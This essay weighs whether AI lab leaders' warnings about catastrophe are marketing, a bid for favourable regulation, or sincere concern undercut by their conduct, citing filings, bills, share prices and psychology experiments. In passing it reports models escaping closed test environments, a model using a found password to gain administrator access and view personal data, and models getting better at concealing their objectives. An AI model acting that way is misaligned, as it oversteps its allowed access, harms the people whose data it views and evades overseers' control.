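Nobody in these experiments was buying AI, so any lesson for Amodei or Altman is an inference. That inference may hold even though human extinction is far from a minor flaw, because an enormous danger can still give an individual customer little reason to stop buying. A smoker who believes the warning on the packet can protect himself by not smoking. But if Marta, the imaginary hospital pharmacist, believes Amodei's botnet forecast and cancels her Claude subscription, she remains almost exactly as exposed to the botnet as before. The danger may therefore matter less to her decision to subscribe than a minor flaw such as a slow website.

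AI also differs from cigarettes in that its danger and its appeal can have the same source. A cigarette's cancer risk is no evidence of its quality, but a system that could take over the internet must be very good at computing. Warning about AI is more like a restaurant admitting that it has few tables, from which diners may infer that it is cosy.

The advertising argument explains warnings about AI's power much better than warnings about losing control of it. A hospital that wants software to manage its drug stocks may like to hear that a model is brilliant, but not that it hides its aims or ignores instructions. If the labs were only advertising, they would have reason to describe their systems as immensely powerful and perfectly obedient. Yet Altman has warned that people could lose control of AI, and Anthropic admits that its models have become better at concealing their objectives. Such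 admissions may still help a company that sells itself as the one most likely to solve the problem.

In the Steinhart experiments, the researchers also tried to test whether a voluntary warning works differently from a compulsory one, but most participants refused to believe that an advertiser had volunteered the warning. Because Amodei and Altman did volunteer theirs, some listeners will credit them and others will look for a hidden benefit. The four experiments don't show which response is more common.

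### Share prices after the September warnings

Investors could first trade on the September statements on Monday 14 September 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet listed on a stock exchange, so the day's prices show how investors judged their suppliers and competitors. The S&P 500 fell 0.48 percent and the technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 0.56 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Chipmakers fell further, with Nvidia down 3.4 percent and Micron down 5.3 percent, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*.

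Shares in some of the chipmakers' largest customers rose. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, rose almost 2 percent during the morning, Microsoft 1.6 percent and Meta about 1.4 percent. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told her that if progress slowed, these companies could stop building data centres and collect the profits from those they already had. Another analyst, Dan Ives, thought Meta and other developers could use a slowdown to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

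Investors sold shares in the companies that make AI's chips. An advertisement for AI's power should have led them to buy those shares, so they were probably responding to the proposal to slow down, and they gave it at least some chance of happening. Luria doubted it would happen, because no lab had announced a halt to training. The gains at Alphabet and Meta suggest that a slower pace need not hurt every company that builds AI, which weakens the case for treating support for a slowdown as a statement against interest.

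One day's share prices are weak evidence, especially since oil was above $105 a barrel that day, the yield on 30-year US government bonds reached 5.38 percent, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. All of these could have pushed shares down regardless of Amodei.

The timing of the companies' own share sales is slightly awkward for the advertising argument. If the warnings were meant to prepare investors for a share sale, OpenAI's are hard to explain, because Altman confirmed that its listing would wait until 2027. Anthropic fits better, because Amodei published his essay about six weeks before the company made its prospectus public. But he published his second essay on 30 November, after the company had sold the shares. *Stock market sell-off deepens as Anthropic slides* (Watkins, 2026) reports that Anthropic had listed by 20 November and that its shares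 were falling that day. The fall came during a wider sell-off, and it would be a mistake to attribute it to Amodei's warnings.

### What Anthropic told investors

Before a company first sells shares to the American public, it must file an S-1, which describes its business and the main risks to investors. Journalists had wondered how an AI lab's S-1 would describe the risk that its technology could end the world. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) listed joke risk factors, and the website The State of AI expected lawyers to describe catastrophe in terms of ordinary business risks such as regulation, reputation and liability.

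In a filing made public on 26 October 2026, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it act with great autonomy. The company also described the risk in business terms, warning that a serious accident at any frontier lab could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights a warning that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic added that its ability to measure whether its models behave as intended may decline.

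In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) described the security tests in which Anthropic's models entered other organisations' systems. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

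In Anthropic's IPO filing, the risk section takes up 93 of 335 pages, or almost 70,000 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. The length is weak evidence that Anthropic fears catastrophe, because much of the section concerns computing contracts, customers and staff. Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, used about 50,000 words to describe its own risks. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share listings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

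American law gives companies that sell shares good reason to overstate risks rather than omit them. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who lose money can sue a company that left out an important fact it had to disclose. They have much less scope to sue over exaggerated danger, because those who bought anyway may have paid less as a result, and those who were frightened away usually have no claim. In *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975), would-be investors complained that an overly gloomy prospectus had discouraged them from buying shares at a bargain price. The Supreme Court ruled that people who had neither bought nor sold shares could not sue under the main federal rule against securities fraud.

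Companies also take a legal risk if they describe something that has already happened as a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to pursue such a claim against Alphabet, which had warned of possible security failures without revealing that it had already found one at Google. Anthropic's lawyers would have had reason to disclose the break-ins whatever its executives thought of them.

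The same goes for the statement about existential risk. Amodei had publicly put the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent, and a filing that ignored the subject would have given disappointed shareholders an obvious complaint. Suppose the company had a 95 percent chance of including the statement if its leaders were sincere and a 90 percent chance if they were only advertising. An observer who initially gave sincerity a 50 percent chance would raise that to about 51 percent after reading the statement, so the filing is weak evidence for either side.

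The parts the law did not require are more informative, but they support different conclusions. In a letter to prospective shareholders, Anthropic's founders wrote that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", which links danger to power as the critics describe. Ortutay concluded that AI's enormous risk, combined with its enormous potential, is in some ways the company's main selling point.

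Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, had nearly the opposite impression. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated most problems of controlling AI as routine, and played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. He thought it wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. This restraint is surprising if Anthropic used the danger mainly to attract investors, because it wrote the S-1 for them.

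## The case that the warnings are a bid for favourable regulation

Frightening forecasts about AI reach legislators as well as investors, and some critics think Amodei and Altman ask for rules because they expect to do well under them.

### How a company can profit from its own regulation

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule that keeps out competitors is worth a great deal to a few companies, so they hire lobbyists to get it. Millions of customers pay for the rule, but none loses enough to organise against it. For example, American states in the 1930s tended to set stricter weight limits for trucks where railways had more to lose from truck competition.

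Steven Salop and David Scheffman (1983) showed that a company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs, as long as the rule raises its rivals' costs enough. Suppose a safety law requires every AI developer to spend $20 million a year on audits, paperwork and security staff. That is 0.2 percent of revenue for a large developer with sales of $10 billion. A small one with sales of $50 million would have to spend 40 percent, so it closes. If the large developer picks up half of the small one's sales and keeps 40 cents of each dollar as profit, it gains $10 million, half of what it spends to comply. If six such competitors close, it gains $60 million and ends up $40 million ahead.

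A law with a high size threshold is a poor way to get rid of start-ups. If the law exempts developers with revenue below $500 million, all six small competitors survive, and the large developer pays $20 million without eliminating any of them. It might still gain a little on a mid-sized rival, since a company with revenue of $600 million would spend 3.3 percent of it on compliance.

Sincere and self-interested people can also support the same law. The economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, illustrated this in 1983 with American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because their legal competitors had to close for the day. Politicians could take the bootleggers' side while quoting the Baptists. But the two groups would disagree about enforcement, because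 only the Baptists wanted the police to arrest bootleggers. The details of the laws a company supports or resists are therefore better evidence of its motives than the dangers it warns about.

A single AI company can be both Baptist and bootlegger, supporting a rule on moral grounds while profiting from it. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's strategy of showing other labs that careful development is possible works better if Anthropic is the leading company, though he admitted that being ahead also speeds up the field. If he is right, he has a moral reason to want Anthropic to lead, which his shareholders also want. Legislators could then learn very little from his sincerity about whether a rule he favours also enriches him.

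### The accusation, from 2023 to 2025

In May 2023 Altman suggested to a US Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. By that autumn, two prominent AI researchers were accusing the labs of trying to capture the regulators. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the accusation against Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name, and Hassabis rejected it.

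Licensing would be hard on open-source developers, because they can't recall a model once others have copied it. But LeCun's employer, Meta, was giving away its own Llama models, so he too was defending his company's interests. These interests don't make his argument wrong or the labs' warnings false.

Many academics shared the suspicion. In the last week of October 2023, Axios' *Expert survey* polled 216 computer science professors at 67 of the top 100 American programmes, and 56 percent called the leaders of AI companies "extremely" or "somewhat" disingenuous in their calls for regulation. The professors were inferring motives, so the result doesn't show that they thought AI was safe. It also doesn't show which motive they had in mind, since someone who thinks the executives secretly oppose regulation could give the same answer as someone who thinks they want to write it. Axios also cautioned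 that the professors were experts in technology, not politics.

The dispute became more personal in October 2025, when Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay comparing people who think about AI to a child afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair, but Clark wrote that with AI the light reveals real creatures. He said he was both optimistic and deeply afraid, and urged the public to force the labs to publish more about problems such as misaligned systems and job losses.

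David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Clark said he found the attack perplexing. A week later, Amodei said in a statement that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He added that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

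Amodei's point about customers is weaker than his point about the exemption. Most start-ups that buy from Anthropic build products on Claude, and Anthropic gains when they grow. A start-up that trains its own model competes with Anthropic. Anthropic could want many customers and few competitors, so its good relations with customers do not answer Sacks. The exemption does answer him, at least for companies below its threshold. Sacks is also a venture capitalist, and venture capitalists profit when start-ups face fewer rules.

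### What the companies did about California's bills

Two California bills are good tests of the accusation. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down and accept outside audits, and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. It would have covered only models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting among other things that smaller models might be just as dangerous. In 2025 he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

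| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed it and argued for federal rules instead | Asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements in its place |
| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it |
| Google | Opposed it | Took no prominent position, though trade groups it belongs to opposed the bill |
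| Meta | Opposed it | Lobbied against it, then called it a positive step once Newsom had signed it |

These positions are hard to reconcile with a plan to shut out small competitors. Altman and Hassabis had signed the extinction statement in 2023, yet OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, the first serious attempt to turn such concerns into binding law. The bill's cost threshold would have exempted nearly every start-up, so it would have burdened the large companies while giving them little protection from new rivals. To get rules that only they could afford, the companies would have needed a lower threshold, and they did not ask for one.

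The evidence better fits a different version of the accusation, that the labs want mild rules of their own design instead of strict ones. OpenAI's preference for federal rules fits this version, since Congress had passed none. Anthropic's conduct partly fits it too. In 2024 it asked California's lawmakers to drop a planned state agency and to limit the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred, and they made many of the changes it wanted. Anthropic then supported SB 53, which mostly required large developers to do what Anthropic already did voluntarily. The law therefore required few changes from Anthropic, but it also required few from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had published their own safety frameworks.

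### Anthropic's draft federal bill

The evidence for this second version became stronger in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential draft of a federal law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

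The draft would also have overridden some state AI laws on public disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation. Disclosure and incident reporting are the main subjects of SB 53. Independent evaluators would have checked the labs' models and had 72 hours to report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department. The labs could have paid these evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

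Safety advocates compared the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in the House in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that Anthropic's version would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. He thought the company had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. The draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and Stanciuc reports that Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI warned they would end up competing to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price.

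Sacks attacked the same draft for nearly the opposite reason. The draft treated any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier model, a tenth of the threshold in California's laws. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his prediction that this would eventually cover much smaller companies. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed number of operations covers more developers every year, whereas a revenue threshold continues to exempt small companies.

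Both criticisms could be right. A law can burden start-ups with paperwork and also make it difficult for the government to stop a large lab, and such a law would greatly benefit large labs. But Anthropic had not hidden its general position. Its spokesperson said the bill followed a policy framework the company had been promoting to lawmakers since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The damage thresholds also resemble those in California's laws, so Anthropic did not invent them for its own benefit.

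After the criticism, Anthropic told lawmakers it would rewrite its wording on state laws, which it said had been "not precise enough". By 30 November, Amodei was arguing that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Either the October draft had misstated the company's view or the company changed its view under pressure. Either way, the public learned what Anthropic was asking for only through a leak, which is a reason to judge a lab by its draft laws as well as its essays.

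### Political spending

The companies and their executives have also funded opposing sides in elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry and opposes most state regulation, launched in August 2025 with backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It said it had raised $125 million by the start of 2026. Fortune (2026) described Brockman as its biggest donor and reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, is considered a force behind it. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections in 2026. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

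Anthropic's gift was less than a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised, so most of the industry's known political money was going to opponents of regulation. This counts against the claim that the labs as a group are frightening the public in order to be regulated. It is also awkward for OpenAI, because its president was funding opponents of regulation months before he and Altman wrote jointly about the need for limits on AI.

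Anthropic's donation is weaker evidence of its motives. A sincerely worried company would pay to elect legislators who favour safety rules, and so would a company that expected to profit from the rules. The donation would cost both companies about the same, so it does not qualify as a costly signal of sincerity.

### The largest technology companies have mostly played the danger down

In *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a late 2024 essay on his site Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely replied that if talk of extinction served big technology companies, more of them would probably join in. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms. Lovely looked up what their leaders had said about AI and human extinction, and found that Musk was the only current head of such a firm to have called AI an existential risk.

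The others were mostly dismissive or silent. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AI becoming as capable as people. Huang told a journalist that AI was no different from a microwave oven. Sundar Pichai of Google was a partial exception, conceding in a television interview that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology.

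Lovely also retold a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, in which Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 and tried to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world with AI. He evidently expected such warnings to lead to regulation he would dislike. Lovely thinks most AI companies feel the same way, and noted that Altman and Amodei had begun to sound more optimistic as their companies grew.

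This is good evidence against a conspiracy of the whole industry, but regulatory capture doesn't require one. In Stigler's example, railways wanted limits on trucks and trucking companies did not. Nvidia would lose chip sales under almost any restriction. Meta gave its models away in 2024 and had more to fear from licensing than OpenAI, which kept its best models private. The pattern Lovely found is therefore roughly what one would expect if each company said what suited it, or if the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic had worried about AI before they had companies to protect. Altman's record supports the second explanation. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

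### Whom a limit on AI's capabilities would bind

Altman and Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that the labs agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. A lab could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would loosen as safety methods improved. They argued that shared rules would keep cautious labs from falling behind. They cited OpenAI, which had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, and said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

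They suggested using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. If it always gives the correct one a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, and if that probability rises to 1/4, its perplexity falls to 4. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure eight days earlier and published the company's own scores. He acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that publishing them gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Disclosing commercially useful information like this is better evidence of sincerity than asking for a rule.

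A perplexity limit would not burden start-ups, because their models are too weak to come near it. It would stop whichever lab was best at pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, while labs further behind could keep catching up. If the limit were close to today's best models, OpenAI would be among the first to stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that OpenAI's scores show a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to its next internal model. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for violations. Downes (2026), in a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying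 there are no limits.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own pretraining curve, but raised three objections to using the measure as a limit.

He first objected that perplexity does not capture anything a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, cites his figures showing that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability, against 149 for o3. A perplexity limit could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

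He also thought labs could easily cheat by changing their training to worsen the score without worsening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that can never produce the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, though it may be brilliant at everything else. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones.

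Finally, Kaplan objected that labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan wanted labs to track other measures alongside perplexity, including a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

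The details don't fit very well with the suspicion that two competitors were each promoting the measure that suited them. A limit on overall capability would bind the lab with the most capable model, and Karpf judged in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026) that Anthropic was winning the race. Kaplan was therefore asking for a measure that might well restrict his own company first. It is hard to say which lab a perplexity limit would stop first, because labs divide text into fragments differently and their scores are not directly comparable. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group with no model to sell, shared several of Kaplan's concerns but still thought a perplexity limit would be better than no limit, if a reasonable third party enforced it.

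Amodei announced another kind of limit on 30 November. Lotz reports that after training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research on improving future models. If Congress made this wait compulsory, it would delay only the labs in the lead and give the others two more weeks to catch up.

Limits of this kind would therefore do little to keep out new competitors. They could still benefit the leading labs by letting all of them spend less on an expensive race. Companies that agree to improve their products more slowly resemble a cartel, which is why Amodei thought some agreements might need an antitrust waiver. The slower progress might hurt customers even if every executive involved was sincere. As Karpf argues, even if Amodei's concern is genuine, it does not follow that the industry should be allowed to police itself.

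### How voluntary steps can head off stricter laws

A company that wants to avoid strict regulation can also restrain itself a little before legislators act. In experiments on environmental policy, Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz found that fairly modest voluntary programmes by companies made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek stricter laws (*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, 2019). The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

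The claim that embedded evaluators or a two-week wait at an AI company would have the same effect is an inference. The effect would be most worrying in the case of Altman and Brockman's proposal, which asks every frontier lab to join and leaves enforcement undecided. Legislators might feel less pressure to act because the whole industry had promised to behave, even though no lab had yet given up anything specific. Amodei, by contrast, presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as a first step towards the law he wants Congress to pass. They could still reduce demand for that law, even if Anthropic does not intend this.

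## The case that the concern is sincere but the conduct undercuts it

Someone can believe everything Amodei says about the danger of AI and want him to stop building it for that reason. An executive who really puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent is helping to expose billions of people to it without asking them, which is worse than exaggerating a risk he privately thinks is tiny. Some poll respondents, unprompted, raise the contradiction between believing AI is this dangerous and building it.

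Critics can believe that AI leaders mean their warnings and still object that the leaders' work adds to the danger. The leaders say they are sincere but dispute that their work has this effect.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, four days before Amodei's essay. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he also said that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. If the warnings were advertising, one would expect these people to sound more alarmed in public.

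He had different complaints about his two employers. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were racing to get there first because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. CTech's *Gambling with our lives* quotes him calling this "a hubristic gamble" that should not start inside a private company.

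Colleagues who stayed at Anthropic confirmed much of this. Hubinger added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (ensuring that AI far more capable than people does what people intend) and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

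Coxon and Hubinger agree about what people at Anthropic believe, although one left over it and the other stayed. Their agreement is good evidence that the fear is sincere. A company marketing itself as the one that can control AI would hardly want its head of alignment research to admit that it has no plan. The agreement is weaker evidence that the danger is real, because people who already fear AI are more likely to take a safety job at Anthropic.

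Coxon's account is also weak evidence of specific misconduct. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He expected competitive pressure to make it cut corners later, but he mainly objected to its decision to race at all.

The computer scientist Cal Newport was angrier, though he is not persuaded that AI could cause extinction. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent by themselves. He suspects that the labs' leaders sincerely hold something like a religious faith in superintelligence, and he wants them to stop building agents that run for days with hacking tools and no supervision. The researchers' sincerity lowered his trust in the labs.

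### Experiments on hypocrisy

Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* that people dislike hypocrites for falsely implying, by condemning a misdeed, that they do not commit it themselves. In the first of five studies, 619 people read stories about misdeeds such as doping in a track team or cheating in an exam. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the misdeed, but only if they knew nothing about how that character behaved. A second study found that condemning a misdeed improved a character's reputation more than saying outright that he did not commit it.

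In the third study, 451 people judged characters who all did something wrong, such as downloading music illegally. Some characters had condemned the act beforehand (hypocrites), some had denied doing it (liars) and some had said nothing (silent offenders). On a sliding scale, hypocrites averaged 32, liars 36 and silent offenders 45. Hypocrites scored about a quarter of a standard deviation below liars and about 0.8 standard deviations below silent offenders. In a replication with 338 people, silent offenders again scored well ahead, but hypocrites scored only 1.5 points below liars, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

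The fourth study introduced "honest hypocrites", who condemned an act but admitted that they sometimes did it themselves. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, participants judged them no worse than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. The fifth study showed that admitting to an unrelated but equally serious misdeed did not help.

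A lab leader who says "I am building it" seems to be an honest hypocrite, or even no hypocrite at all. Nobody thinks that Amodei abstains from building AI, and he condemns only careless development. If his warnings create a false impression, it is about how careful Anthropic is, and admitting that he builds AI doesn't correct that. His company's safety record therefore matters more to the charge of hypocrisy than the fact that it trains models. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* sets his January warning beside what followed. In February Anthropic abandoned a unilateral commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages risk as its models improve, and in April a model escaped from a closed test environment.

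Honesty also helped the hypocrites in the experiment very little. It raised people's opinion of them only to the level of offenders who had said nothing, whom people still disliked for what they had done. By analogy, candour might stop people from thinking worse of Amodei than of a competitor who builds the same systems and says nothing, but it would not make people trust either one with those systems.

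### Climate advisers with large carbon footprints

Research on climate advice is less encouraging for people who admit their own conduct. In Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect*, Shahzeen Attari, who studies how people think about energy use, recalls giving a seminar where a listener asked why anyone should believe her, since she had flown there. In 2016 she, David Krantz and Elke Weber tested the objection on about 3,000 Americans, according to Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016). Participants imagined attending a talk in which a leading climate researcher advised them to fly less and use less energy. They then learned about the researcher's own habits and rated his or her credibility from −1 to +1.

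Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support*, repeated the test with 3,646 people and added a question about policy. Each participant read that the researcher recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power, and that an audience member then asked about his home energy use.

| Measure | Modest home, low energy bill | Large home, high energy bill |
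|---|---|---|
| Credibility in 2016 (−1 to +1) | +0.55 | 0.00 |
| Credibility in 2019 (−1 to +1) | +0.51 | +0.07 |

The researcher with the large home answered the question truthfully and still lost credibility, by about 22 percent of the scale's length in 2019. Support for his policy fell much less. It dropped by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, or 5 percent of the scale's length, for five of the policies, and by a statistically insignificant 0.07 points for renewable energy. If AI leaders' audiences react in the same way, the leaders' conduct will damage trust in them far more than it damages support for the rules they want.

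However, the credibility scores exaggerate the loss of trust. Two of the six statements used to calculate them were about whether the researcher's behaviour matched his advice and whether he had good reasons for it. Changed answers to those two could account for the whole drop, even if nobody thought any worse of his science.

A further experiment, with 1,772 people, presented the researcher as someone who used to fly often or waste energy at home but had since changed his ways. Even partial reform restored his credibility to about the level of someone with a small footprint. An AI company might likewise regain trust by changing what it does, but the comparison is loose. The researcher had cut back on what he warned about, whereas a lab that lets in outside evaluators is still building more capable AI.

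A half-hearted change could also make matters worse. Choi (2022), in *Feeling One Thing and Doing Another*, found that people judged someone who repeated a misdeed more hypocritical if he had expressed guilt about it than if he had expressed shame, apparently because guilt sounds like a promise to change. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated the summer's break-ins. But OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

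The climate researcher asked his audience for sacrifices he would not make himself. Amodei and Altman mostly ask for limits that would bind their own companies, which should make them look less hypocritical. But heating one researcher's home has no noticeable effect on the climate, while a frontier lab is one of a handful of companies that could cause the harm Amodei and Altman describe. The participants' reaction is a bad sign for any executive who argues that stopping alone would change little, because the researcher could have made the same argument with more justification.

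Psychologists also disagree about what hypocrisy is. In *Moral Cleansing as Hypocrisy*, O'Connor, Effron and Lucas discuss the theory that hypocrites enjoy moral benefits they do not deserve. On that view, openness may not clear a lab leader of hypocrisy if he gains a reputation for conscience, and a fortune, from work he calls dangerous. Dong and colleagues (2021) found that people judge competent hypocrites more harshly because their hypocrisy seems more deliberate and self-interested. Most people presumably regard the head of a leading AI company as competent.

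*The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* argues that people are most likely to point out a speaker's inconsistency when the message threatens them and they want to dismiss it. Even if Amodei is a hypocrite, his botnet forecast is just as likely to come true.

### The defence that a careful developer is better than a careless one

The leaders reply that somebody will build powerful AI whatever any one company does. If a careful developer stops, its customers and researchers move to less careful competitors and the danger remains. By staying at the frontier, it can study the most capable models, attract good safety researchers and influence policy. It can also publish safety practices that its competitors may copy, which the blogger Dubach describes as a race to the top. It has to succeed commercially to do any of this, since a developer that falls behind no longer sets the standard.

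Anthropic has called its position "a calculated bet" and denied that it involves cognitive dissonance. A forum commenter, kouteiheika, quoted the passage scornfully and thought the real danger was that the rich and powerful would keep AI for themselves, which careful development would not prevent. The Next Web was more sympathetic and called the companies' situation "not hypocrisy but a trap".

Some invented figures show what the defence depends on. Suppose a careful lab has a 40 percent chance of building superhuman AI first, and that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if it wins and 20 percent if a competitor does. The overall risk is

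0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.16.

If the careful lab drops out, the overall risk rises to 20 percent, so it does some good by staying. But suppose its presence makes every lab hurry, raising its own risk to 15 percent and its competitors' to 25 percent. The overall risk becomes 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.21, or 21 percent, which is slightly worse than if the lab had never taken part, even though it is still as far ahead of its competitors in safety. The defence therefore has to show both that the lab is careful and that it does not speed up the race too much.

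There is some reason for doubt, because each attempt to create a safer AI developer has added another competitor. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google to develop the technology alone. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to set up a more careful company in 2021.

The leaders also have a financial interest in believing the defence. Quartz notes that Amodei's January essay called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap". Every lab can tell itself that it is the careful one. Coxon told Axios that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead.

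Even if the defence is sound, it justifies building only while others would carry on regardless, so a lab could not use it to refuse a joint slowdown that its competitors would keep to. Amodei's September proposal is consistent with this. Once the four largest labs had endorsed a slower pace, each had less reason to blame the others, but they had not agreed on terms, and Chinese developers had made no such promise.

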